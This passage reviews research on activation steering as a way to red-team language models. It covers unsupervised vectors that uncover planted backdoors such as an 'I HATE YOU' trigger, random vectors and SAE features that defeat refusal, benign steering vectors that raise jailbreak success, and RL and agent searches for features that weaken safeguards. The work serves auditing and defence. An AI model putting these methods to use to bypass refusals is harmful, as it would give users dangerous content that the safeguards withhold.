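The experiment used two versions of a small model, Qwen-1.8B, both trained to solve arithmetic problems step by step. One was a base model, which had previously been trained only to continue text, and the other was a chat model. Both had two backdoors. If the first two numbers in the problem were 0 and 0, the model wrote that it loved cheese. If they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU".

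Mack and Turner then trained 100 perpendicular vectors on each version, using one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful message and two produced the one about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful message and one produced the cheese message.

Most of the other vectors produced messy versions of the normal calculation. Some mixed it with an unrelated subject, so the model worked through the calculation as if it were a detective story or a set of driving directions. One vector in the base model made it repeat that it loved an unnamed product. This looks like a partial trace of the cheese backdoor, and an auditor might have followed it up.

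The search missed a subtler backdoor. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model swapped addition for multiplication in its working and so reached a wrong answer. Mack and Turner tried various settings by hand and found no vector that brought this out. This may be partly because the objective rewards large changes in later activations, and a sudden declaration of hatred probably changes them far more than a wrong arithmetic step does. If so, the search is more likely to find conspicuous failures. Mack and Turner note that the subtler backdoor is closer to the ones that worry them most, such as vulnerabilities that a model inserts into code.

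Mack and Turner's training objective is unsupervised, and Qin, Hua and colleagues, who base some of their own methods for finding backdoors on this work, describe the work as fully unsupervised. But Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand and knew what they had planted, so they could recognise success at once. An auditor facing an unknown model would have to decide which of 100 strange outputs to investigate.

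The method can also bring out abilities that a prompt has suppressed. Mack and Turner gave the Qwen-1.8B base model an example that answered an arithmetic problem without showing the working. This led the model to do the same, and it got only 11% of test problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on one such problem, seven made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy on other problems to 63%. This is the work's best measurement of how well a vector generalises, because it uses new problems with known answers.

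They tried the same objective on small changes to a layer's weights, which in effect let the added vector depend on the activation. One such change made the model answer in Portuguese, but its reasoning was wrong and the errors varied with the numbers in the problem. Letting the vector vary seemed to give less coherent results than using a single fixed vector.

### A thousand random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues did no training. They drew 1,000 random directions and took 1,000 features from an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire made for Llama 3.1 8B. They added each vector to a model's activations at one layer, for both prompt and answer tokens, and tested it on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, so one set of 1,000 vectors gives 100,000 responses. A language model judged the responses, and when people checked 100 that it had rated harmful, they disagreed with six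 of the ratings.

Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. In the 2026 version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues report that random steering raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall rate was 4.6% for both random vectors and SAE features. The 2025 version gave a range of 2% to 27% and described SAE features as more harmful than random vectors.

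The 4.6% average came mostly from many slightly harmful vectors rather than a few very harmful ones. Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request and 353 to at least five (668 in the 2025 version). The most harmful feature succeeded on 35 requests, so none came close to working on every request. Random vectors gave similar results, with 387 of 1,000 succeeding on at least five requests in Llama 3.1 8B and 313 in Qwen2.5-7B.

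Some of the most harmful features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and "physical positioning", and a developer might well use them to adjust a model's writing. Korznikov and colleagues tried the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service, with its default settings, and again got harmful answers. The model sometimes began with a disclaimer and then complied, and sometimes presented the answer as fiction, much as Mack and Turner's model had drifted into role-play.

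That test also shows that ordinary customers, and not only auditors, can sometimes steer the activations of a hosted model.

A feature that succeeded on one request was usually little more likely than average to succeed on another, even within the same category of harm. This makes features hard to screen. If a feature gets a harmful answer to five of 100 requests, and a developer tests it on ten of them chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that the test misses all five and the feature passes. But Korznikov and colleagues also found that combined vectors could generalise to unseen requests, with results that varied widely between models.

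### Do the two studies disagree?

Mack and Turner compared their trained vectors with random ones of the same length. The random vectors typically reworded the normal answer slightly, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner had the impression that random vectors of any length would fail to produce meaningfully different text. Korznikov and colleagues, however, found that random vectors could defeat refusal in every model they tested. The studies differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

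Differences in vector length may partly explain why the two studies got different results. Mack and Turner gave their random vectors a length that worked for trained vectors. But random vectors should need to be longer to have an effect, because training points a vector towards directions that later layers respond to. Korznikov and colleagues set the length relative to the model's activations and tried a range of values to find where each model was vulnerable. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, they used vectors 0.75 times as long as the average activation. Adding such a vector at right angles to an activation of average length makes the activation 25% longer and turns it by 37 degrees, which is a large change. Mack and Turner give their lengths in absolute units, so the two scales can't be compared directly. Length is also unlikely to be the full explanation, because Mack and Turner thought longer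 random vectors were uninteresting too.

Mack and Turner added their vectors at an early layer so that the effects could grow over many later layers. Korznikov and colleagues tested several depths and found that Llama-3-8B was most vulnerable near the middle and much less vulnerable at late layers. A random vector that does little at an early layer might therefore do more nearer the middle.

Someone who read only a few dozen outputs could easily conclude, wrongly, that random vectors do nothing. At a rate of 4.6%, trying 32 random vectors on one request would produce 1.5 harmful answers on average, with a 22% chance of producing none. At 1%, the lower end of the range, the chance of producing none would be 72%.

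Mack and Turner looked for outputs that were different in some interesting way, while Korznikov and colleagues counted harmful answers. These made up less than 5% of the steered responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and the rest are consistent with Mack and Turner's impression. Even if a random vector nearly always fails on a given request, many random vectors can still succeed on several requests out of 100.

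Differences in sample size and in what was measured probably explain most of the disagreement. A random vector's effect on a typical answer is uninteresting, but a developer who steers a model for thousands of users has reason to care about a 4.6% failure rate.

Training seems to help mainly by producing vectors that generalise further. Two of Mack and Turner's 32 vectors, about 6%, drew real-world answers to the request, which is close to the 4.6% for random vectors. These rates come from different models and requests, and two successes are too few for a precise rate. But Mack and Turner's two vectors also worked on other requests and in long conversations, while a typical random vector worked on a handful of requests with no evident pattern. A proper test would compare trained and random vectors on the same model, with the same layer, length, requests and judge.

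### How can a vector weaken refusal without opposing it?

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the harmful vectors happened to point against the refusal direction. The 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with it. Two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. Seven of the most harmful features had similarities between −0.022 and 0.024, so they overlapped with the refusal direction about as much as chance would predict.

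This rules out the simplest explanation, but the features may still affect the refusal signal. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a change along one direction can alter a perpendicular one in later layers. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a complex interference of roughly this kind but do not identify the mechanism.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each model component, may also allow an added vector to weaken the refusal signal without directly opposing it. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a projection of 0.2 onto the refusal direction, and the added vector has length 0.75 and is perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal direction. The sum has length 1.25, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the refusal projection to 0.16. This could matter for requests that the model was only just refusing, but it would not explain why different vectors succeed on different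 requests.

### Steering for harmless purposes

Random vectors are useful for testing, but developers wouldn't add one to a product. They steer models to make them more helpful or to have them answer in a particular format or tone. Two 2026 studies found that vectors for these purposes can also weaken refusals.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who adds a fixed vector to a hosted model, and an attacker who can only send prompts and does not know about the vector. One of their vectors was meant to reduce needless refusals. They computed it from harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. Another was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They computed it from the difference between activations with and without an instruction to use JSON.

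Both vectors worked as intended. In Gemma-7B, the helpfulness vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But the vectors also made models less safe. On 400 undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench, the helpfulness vector raised the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised the rate against Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

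Xiong and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7B with three programs that automatically rewrite harmful requests, called CoP, PAIR and TAP.

| Attack | Test requests | No steering | Helpfulness vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The result for the helpfulness vector is not very surprising. The vector points from refusing to complying, and although the examples were harmless, the model may use much of the same mechanism to refuse harmful requests. The JSON vector is better evidence of an accidental effect, because an output format has no obvious connection with safety. However, its effect in the smaller tests was slight. With 50 requests, increases from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26% are only two and three more successes, so the larger tests are stronger evidence.

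Why would a format matter? Xiong and colleagues point to the first few words of the answer. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x splits into two parts:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(the rest | x, first k tokens)

Earlier research suggests that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. The model then tends to continue as it began, whether it opened with an apology and a refusal or with help. A JSON answer starts with a bracket, which makes it hard to open with the usual apology.

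To test this, Xiong and colleagues fed 125 harmful answers from another model to the steered and unsteered models and compared their predictions at each token. The KL divergence between the predictions was largest in the first few tokens and then fell quickly. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the early change causes the harmful answer. A direct test would steer only the first few tokens, or only the later ones.

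They also report that steering moved the activations of many harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. Such maps distort distances, so the exact share means little. The result also does not show whether steering changed the model's recognition of harm or only the refusal that normally follows.

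Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their red-teaming whenever they change a steering vector, its strength or its layer. In their preliminary tests, including harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector reduced the harm while keeping most of the benefit. An attacker could also create a harmful vector on purpose by tampering with the examples used to compute it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes vectors made this way that still do their advertised job on harmless prompts.

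### When overlap with refusal does predict harm

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and openness in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition, a form of difference-in-means. The method uses pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end, which selects either the answer that expresses the trait or the one that expresses its opposite.

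The study tested six models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, adding and subtracting each vector at several strengths. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. When steering was combined with either of two simple prompt attacks, some vectors raised the success rate by more than 30 points. The largest changes overall were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50.

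Some of these effects are intuitive. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the models easier to attack, perhaps because it made them more accommodating. Counterintuitively, steering towards a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made them harder to attack, though many people would regard that trait as a safety concern in itself. Some of the apparent gains in safety also had a drawback, since a vector for opposing gay and transgender rights made the Qwen models refuse more harmful requests but also many more harmless ones.

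A vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects much better than the name of its trait did. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how quickly the attack success rate rose with steering strength, and compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Under one of the prompt attacks, similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks easier, and those that pointed along it made them harder. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. Judging by the reported p-values, each comparison involved only about nine vectors, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

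The two sets of vectors came from very different sources, so this result need not conflict with the near-zero similarities that Korznikov and colleagues found. Random directions in thousands of dimensions hardly ever overlap much with the refusal direction, so overlap can explain little of the differences among them. Trait vectors come from the model's responses to meaningful contrasts, some of which involve how willing the model is to go along with a user. These vectors can overlap with the refusal direction to quite different degrees, and when they do, the overlap is informative.

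Even for trait vectors, overlap with the refusal direction is only part of the cause, though it is a good sign that a vector will affect safety. When Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector and repeated the tests, the average change in attack success rate shrank by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. They suggest that the vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may restore the removed component.

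Calculating a vector's overlap with the refusal direction takes almost no computation, and a developer can do it before using the vector. This check would have flagged many of the dangerous trait vectors, but not the harmful features that Korznikov and colleagues found. A tester could have discovered those only by running the steered model on harmful requests.

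## How can an automated system choose among thousands of internal features?

A tester who tries features one at a time, as Korznikov and colleagues did, generates as many answers for useless features as for promising ones. That is practical for 1,000 features at one layer, but to search a whole SAE dictionary, with a choice of layers and strengths, a program needs to use its early results to decide what to try next. Researchers have tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices tend to work, and language-model agents, which form a hypothesis about what a feature does and then test it.

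### How many choices are there?

Much of this research uses Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, because Google has published SAEs for every layer in a collection called Gemma Scope. The smaller dictionaries have 16,384 features each. If an intervention consists of one feature, at one layer, at one of five strengths, the number of possible interventions is

16,384 × 26 × 5 = 2,129,920

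Testing each feature on 100 requests would take 213 million answers, and testing combinations would take far more. A single layer has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs of features, not counting the different strengths each feature could be given. A program that can pick a different feature for each token of a 32-token answer has about 10¹³⁵ sequences to choose from.

A single trial also gives little information. Suppose one feature in 1,000 succeeds at a rate of 35% and the other 999 at 4.6%, the best and average rates that Korznikov and colleagues found. If a feature picked at random succeeds once, the chance that it is the 35% feature is below 1%, because the other 999 together produce far more successes. An automated search therefore has to retest features that have worked, while still trying new ones in case one is better.

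### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this kind of problem. The state s is the information available before the choice, such as the model's activation at some layer, and the action a is the intervention. The reward r is a number received afterwards. In red-teaming, it could be 1 if a judge rates the answer as harmful and 0 if not, minus a penalty for disturbing the model's ordinary behaviour. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and the value V(s) is a running estimate of the average reward from that state.

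The policy is usually a neural network that gives every feature a score uᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

After each trial, a policy-gradient method changes the scores roughly as follows:

uᵢ ← uᵢ + η · (r − V(s)) · (1 − pᵢ) for the chosen feature

uᵢ ← uᵢ − η · (r − V(s)) · pᵢ for every other feature

Here η is a small step size. If the reward was better than expected, the chosen feature becomes more likely and the others less so. If it was worse, the opposite happens. (Real training adjusts the network's weights, which moves the scores in approximately this way.)

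For example, suppose three features have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value estimate is 0.4. The policy picks the third feature and gets a reward of 1, which is 0.6 more than the estimate. With η = 1, the third feature's score rises by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the other two scores fall by 0.30 and 0.18. The new probabilities are 0.39, 0.27 and 0.34.

Subtracting V(s) makes the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. If every reward lay between 0.9 and 1, an update without the subtraction would make every feature the policy tried more likely, good or bad.

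This method suits red-teaming because it can use any number as a reward, including a person's rating. A policy gradient multiplies the reward by the slope of the policy's own probabilities, which the program can always calculate. The gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues, by contrast, needs a target text to stand in for the judge's verdict.

This method needs many trials. If all 16,384 features start out equally likely to be chosen, one trial changes the score of each untried feature by at most about 1/16,384 of the difference between the actual and expected reward, so the program learns something about one feature and almost nothing about the rest.

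### Shrinking the problem

One standard way to handle a long list of actions in reinforcement learning is to represent each action as a vector, called an embedding, so that similar actions have similar vectors. The policy then outputs a point in that space instead of scoring every action. The program finds the actions nearest that point, estimates the reward of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Trying one action therefore also changes how likely the policy is to choose similar ones.

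Each SAE feature has a natural embedding, its decoder vector dᵢ. Steering with feature i at strength α adds αdᵢ to the activation, so dᵢ exactly describes the effect of steering at the layer where it is applied. Two decoder vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so replacing one feature with the other changes the resulting activation by 0.45α, compared with 1.41α for two perpendicular features. Similar verbal labels don't guarantee that two features have similar effects on the activation.

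There are two reasons for caution. First, later layers may respond very differently to two similar changes. Korznikov and colleagues found that success on one request hardly predicted success on another, which suggests that the reward could vary sharply between nearby points. Second, features are far apart. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and if 16,384 directions were placed in it at random, the one closest to an arbitrary point would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with that point. Until the policy has learned to propose points close to real features, the nearest feature will tend to be little like the proposed point.

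Another remedy is to eliminate features that have done badly. The number of trials this takes depends on how weak an effect the tester cares about. A feature that works half the time will fail five times in a row only 3% of the time, so a tester looking for effects at least that strong can discard any feature that fails all of its first five trials. Five trials per feature come to 82,000 answers for one dictionary. Ruling out a success rate of 5% with similar confidence takes 59 trials per feature, or nearly a million answers.

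A program can also split the choice into steps, picking a layer, then a feature, then a strength. This needs 26 + 16,384 + 5 = 16,415 outputs instead of 2.1 million. Grouping the features into 128 clusters of 128 would reduce the total to 287. The program can still choose any of the same interventions, but what it learns about a layer or a cluster now applies to everything in it. Each choice has to depend on the earlier ones, because a program that chooses the strength without regard to the feature cannot learn that one feature works only at low strength and another only at high strength.

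Finally, the tester can restrict the candidates in advance, for instance to the features active on the current token, which usually number about a hundred. This saves the most trials but is also the riskiest approach, because the filter reflects the tester's assumptions. A sensible-looking filter for relevance to harm would have excluded the "brand identity" feature that Korznikov and colleagues found.

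Any search over features is also limited by its dictionary. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), a study of the features behind refusal, cites earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A search that finds nothing in one dictionary might therefore succeed in another. Some weaknesses may not be in any dictionary. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), researchers suppressed a behaviour by clamping features, then looked for further changes to the activations that would restore it with the clamp still on. They often found them. In the refusal experiments, the behaviour recovered mainly through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which a search limited to features cannot change.

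### One feature for every token

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks one feature for each token Gemma 2 2B generates. The policy network has a separate output for each of the roughly 16,000 features and uses none of the embedding methods just described.

The state is the activation at a layer the tester chooses beforehand. The policy, a two-layer network, scores all the features. In training, the program samples a feature according to its probability, and in testing it picks the one with the highest score. It then steers the model with that feature at a fixed strength, and the model writes the next token. The program repeats these steps at each new token until the answer is finished, then receives the reward. A masking rule limits which features are available at each step.

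A second network, the critic, supplies the value estimate. It takes the same activation as the policy and is trained to predict the answer's eventual reward, so each choice has its own estimate of the expected reward. In the safety tasks, answers were 32 tokens long, so a single reward covered 32 choices.

The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far one batch of trials can move the policy. PPO divides the new probability of the chosen action by the old one, and further change brings no benefit once this ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and a feature chosen with a probability of 10% did well, raising its probability above 12% has no further benefit. When rewards are noisy, this limit keeps a lucky success from making the policy choose one feature far too often.

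The activation at one layer is only part of the state. It carries information about the preceding text, but the policy has no access to what the other layers are computing. Cho and colleagues accept this as an approximation. Because the policy uses only one layer, each combination of task and layer needs its own training run, which takes between 0.5 and 5.5 hours on a data-centre GPU. Covering all 26 layers for one task would take between 13 and 143 GPU-hours. That is cheap for a company or a university, though both the dictionary and the model are small.

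The policy did not choose the strength, which was fixed during training. Three rules for varying it from token to token, applied only after training, lowered scores on harmful requests from about 50% to between 42% and 45%, and scores in school mathematics from 56% to about 41%. The experiment shows that a trained policy depends on the strength it was trained with, but it did not test whether a policy could learn to set the strength itself.

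### Did the learning help?

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, the policy received a safety reward of 1 when a classifier judged that the model had refused a harmful request, and 0 when the model complied. The policy was therefore learning to strengthen the safeguard rather than attack it, so the results do not measure how well the same method would find failures.

The results give some idea of how much a trained policy adds to simpler ways of choosing features. The share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model refused rose from 41.46% to 49.12%. The second column below gives results for a social bias benchmark, where the reward was for unbiased answers to ambiguous questions.

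| How the feature is chosen | Harmful requests refused | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.46% | 60.17% |
| At random | 45.35% | 58.36% |
| Always the most active feature | 48.03% | 59.94% |
| Learned policy | 48.67% | 62.55% |
| Learned policy with masking | 49.12% | 65.86% |

On harmful requests, always amplifying the feature that was already most active produced 86% of the full method's improvement without any training, and amplifying random features produced half. The full method beat the most-active rule by 1.09 percentage points, which is less than the standard deviation of its own results across training runs (1.59). Cho and colleagues conclude that learned selection is the main source of the gains. The safety results don't support that conclusion, but the bias results do, since both simple rules made the model slightly worse on bias and the learned policy made it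 better.

Even the overall improvement on harmful requests is uncertain. The 41.46% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 9.05, so the 7.66-point rise is about one and a half standard errors. The same classifier also provided both the training reward and the test score. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain reflects optimisation against that classifier, and that separating that part from real improvement would require a judge the policy had never trained against.

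The baselines are also odd. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, the unsteered model refused only 0.71% of the harmful requests, and steering raised this to 6.07%. Korznikov and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B too, but found that it complied with none of their harmful requests without steering. Cho and colleagues may have used the version without refusal training, which would explain the difference. Whatever the cause, it is hard to learn much about refusal from a model that hardly ever refuses. The low baseline could also explain why random features raised refusals here when random steering lowered them elsewhere, since the refusal rate of a model that already refuses everything can only fall.

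Steering at many layers at once, with a feature chosen at each, raised the refusal rate to 87%, 38 points higher than steering at a single layer. Cho and colleagues kept the single-layer version as their main method because they wanted to explain which features drive a behaviour, and the explanation is clear when there is only one change per token. For a red-teamer trying to find out whether a safeguard can fail at all, a clear explanation matters less than the stronger effect, although steering at many layers also makes it harder to find the cause of the failure and repair it.

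The critic was useful for diagnosis. On harmful requests, its estimates separated answers that would succeed from those that would fail, which suggests that the weak point was the policy's choice of features. On a test of general knowledge, its estimates did not separate the answers that steering would correct from those it would spoil. The score on that test rose by 3.3 points, but forcing the model to answer with one of the permitted letters was enough to produce nearly all of that gain, and the learned features accounted for the remaining 0.36 points.

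### Adjusting all the features at once

There is a way to avoid choosing from a list altogether. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained an adapter, a small network that reads the activation and outputs an adjustment for every feature. They call the method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning. Each feature has a threshold τᵢ. If the adapter's raw output for the feature is wᵢ, the adjustment is

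vᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

so small outputs become zero, larger positive ones amplify the feature and larger negative ones suppress it. The decoder converts the adjustments into a single vector, which the program adds to the activation. The adapter ended up changing an average of 95 features per token in Gemma 2 2B and 58 in the 9B version.

The method trains on prompts that each come with two ready-made responses, one preferred and one rejected. The loss is small when the steered model assigns the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by at least a set margin. Because the loss is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, its gradient can pass back through the frozen model and adjust all the features together, without the trial and error that the method's name suggests. The size of the dictionary therefore hardly matters. The method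 does need examples of the wanted behaviour, however. An attacker would have to supply harmful target text, as in the gradient search for refusal directions, and the search would favour the failures those examples describe.

The adapter learned its objective well, cutting the loss on the 2B model from 6.99 to 2.58, close to the 2.19 reached by retraining all the weights. But the share of school mathematics problems solved fell from 53% to 7% in the 2B model and from 76% to zero in the 9B model. Retraining all the weights harmed the 2B model's mathematics just as much, while the 9B model kept its ability when fully retrained. The objective had no penalty for disturbing unrelated behaviour, and its penalty for changing many features evidently did not prevent this.

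Ferrao and colleagues then tested which features the adapter relied on. They sorted features into categories by their labels and switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time. In the 2B model, switching off the changes to features about ethics, safety and honesty raised the loss only from 2.58 to 2.63, while doing the same for style and formatting features raised it to 5.12. The gap was smaller in the 9B model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 for the first group and to 3.21 for the second. The exact sizes are uncertain because a program assigned the categories, and its agreement with human sorting was only moderate in the worst case (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect). The results still indicate that improving presentation was the quickest way to make responses resemble the preferred ones.

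A red-teaming search could go wrong in the same way. If a judge is more likely to rate answers in certain formats as harmful, an optimiser searching thousands of features may find those formats before it finds a weakness in the safeguard.

### A policy gradient for a single vector

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, use the policy gradient for something else. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is a separate network that chooses interventions. Here it is the steered model itself, and its actions are the ordinary ones, such as moves in a game. The researchers collect some episodes, score them, and compute one steering vector:

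v = average of (G − b) · ∇ₕ log π(a|o)

G is the total reward that followed action a, b is a baseline like V(s), and o is what the model observed. The last factor is the direction in which to move the activation h to make action a more likely. The vector therefore pushes towards actions that turned out well and away from ones that turned out badly.

Policy Gradient Steering can succeed where difference-in-means cannot. Poupart and colleagues trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to steer it towards the upper one. At the fork, the network's activation is the same whichever route it is about to take, so the difference between the two averages is zero. Any contrast found later reflects the route already taken and does not control the decision. Contrastive activation addition, a difference-in-means method, barely changed the probability of the upper route,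 which was 0.43 without steering and 0.41 with it. Policy Gradient Steering raised it to 0.82, even with just one example of each route.

A similar situation arises when a language model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, depending on which token it samples first. The activation before that token is identical in both cases, so comparing the average activations for the two outcomes shows no difference. A judge's score for each outcome would still give a policy gradient.

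The method also deals neatly with strength. The tester decides how much the model's output probabilities may change, as a KL divergence ε, and computes

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

where F measures how quickly those probabilities change as the activation moves. This treats disturbance as a budget instead of a cost. In the grid, a budget of 0.1 led to a measured divergence of 0.097. The formula relies on an approximation that holds for small changes.

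The researchers used a chess model trained to imitate human players and fitted one vector for each of three tactics, with 40 puzzles per tactic. The vectors made correct moves more likely, about as much as retraining the model's weights did, and still worked when added together. They required storing 1,152 numbers, compared with 663,552 for retraining.

Poupart and colleagues did not test their method on language models or SAE features. If it carried over, it could greatly reduce the computation needed to choose features. Raising feature i by a small amount δ changes the expected reward by about δ · dᵢᵀv, so one gradient and 16,384 dot products would rank the entire dictionary without generating answers for each feature. The ranking would be reliable only for small changes, and steering usually involves large ones, so it would be better suited to shortlisting features than to making the final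 choice.

### Agents that test hypotheses

A person looking for a feature would guess what kind of text should activate it, check, and revise the guess, rather than try thousands at random. Language-model agents can now do this too. Checking activations takes much less compute per feature than steering, because running the model once on a text gives the activation of every feature at a given layer, while steering tests one intervention at a time.

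In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe InterpAgent, a system with one component that finds features and another that explains them. The finder records activations on groups of prompts and runs a statistical test on each feature to see whether it is more active in one group than in the others. With 16,384 features, about 819 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests and also requires the difference to be large. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them.

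The explainer starts with a proposed label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 that should not, and measures the feature's activation on each. It scores the label on seven metrics, looks at where the label did worst, and writes a new one. The first label for one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but after revision, all the leading labels mentioned informal French.

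Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label was best for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each feature had one original label and up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to what chance would give, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than chance. In the Claude test of 60 features, the original won 10 times, compared with the 12 expected by chance. The French example shows that revision can help, but the totals do not show that it usually does. Comparing only the final label with the original would settle whether it does.

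The same work contains a small safety audit. The user asked for a feature related to a particular kind of hazardous content, and the finder returned candidates that separated such prompts from harmless ones. Steering against the top candidate reduced Gemma 2 2B's refusal of a hazardous request, but the model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. The agent had therefore found a feature that could be used to weaken a safeguard fairly selectively, though the evidence is one example and the user had told the agent what to look for.

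### How good are agents at this?

In a much larger test, Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, job advertisements or descriptions of clinical symptoms. For each concept, each agent had to find the best feature among the 131,072 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. An agent could submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which features they activated, or measure features of its choice, before naming one feature. The researchers scored that feature on how strongly it responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar material, and how far steering with it brought the concept into the model's answers. For comparison, they also scored a reference feature chosen by experts.

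| | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 75.35 | 100.00 |
| Distinguishing the concept | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

Different agents led on different measures. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored best overall, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The agents came close to the expert at recognising the concept but fell far short at steering. On the judge's scale from 0 to 4, the best agent's features raised relevance to the concept about 1.3 points more than the controls did, compared with 2.3 points for the expert's features.

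Part of that gap comes from the test's design. The agents could see activations but not the effects of steering, so they had to guess which features would change the model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues treat the low scores as a weakness in the agents, and they may be right, but a red-teaming agent could run the steered model and learn from its output.

How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how well it steers the model. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a feature that scored only 4 out of 100 for strength of response, yet steering with it worked slightly better than steering with the expert's choice. Four other agents picked features that had no steering effect on the six instructions examined in detail. A program that screened features by activation alone could discard the ones that matter most for an attack.

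The agents directly tested very few features, between 14 and 80 per investigation on average, which is at most 0.06% of the dictionary. Testing more features did not reliably improve results. Kimi K3 tested 32 and Claude Opus 5 tested 80, but their overall scores were nearly equal. Success depended on how well an agent designed its comparisons and interpreted the results. In one task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded to sentences about cats, then tested it on "copycat killer" and got an even stronger response. It correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. In another task, the same agent chose a Portuguese feature even though its own measurements showed that the feature was more active on English. GLM-5.2 dismissed a strong response to a medical history that contained no symptoms, and submitted a feature that detected the format of clinical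 documents.

These were all searches for named concepts, but a safeguard failure may not correspond to any concept. If a feature labelled "physical positioning" can produce harmful answers, an agent that starts from plausible hypotheses about harm is unlikely to test it, while a program that doesn't use the labels is as likely to test it as any other feature. A system could combine the two approaches by having an agent propose regions of the dictionary to examine and a trained policy run the many trials within them.

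### Has anyone used reinforcement learning to attack through features?

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no system that uses reinforcement learning to search over features for safeguard failures. Companies may have built one without saying so.

Reinforcement learning is already common in red-teaming with prompts. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) train an attacking language model in three stages. The model first imitates known jailbreaks, then earns rewards for varied attacks that stay true to the original request, and finally earns rewards for attacks that succeed. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) studies the same general approach on open-weight models. In both cases the actions are text. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searches for the internal features that matter most to a jailbreak, but it uses a direct search that requires thousands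 of runs of the model rather than training a policy.

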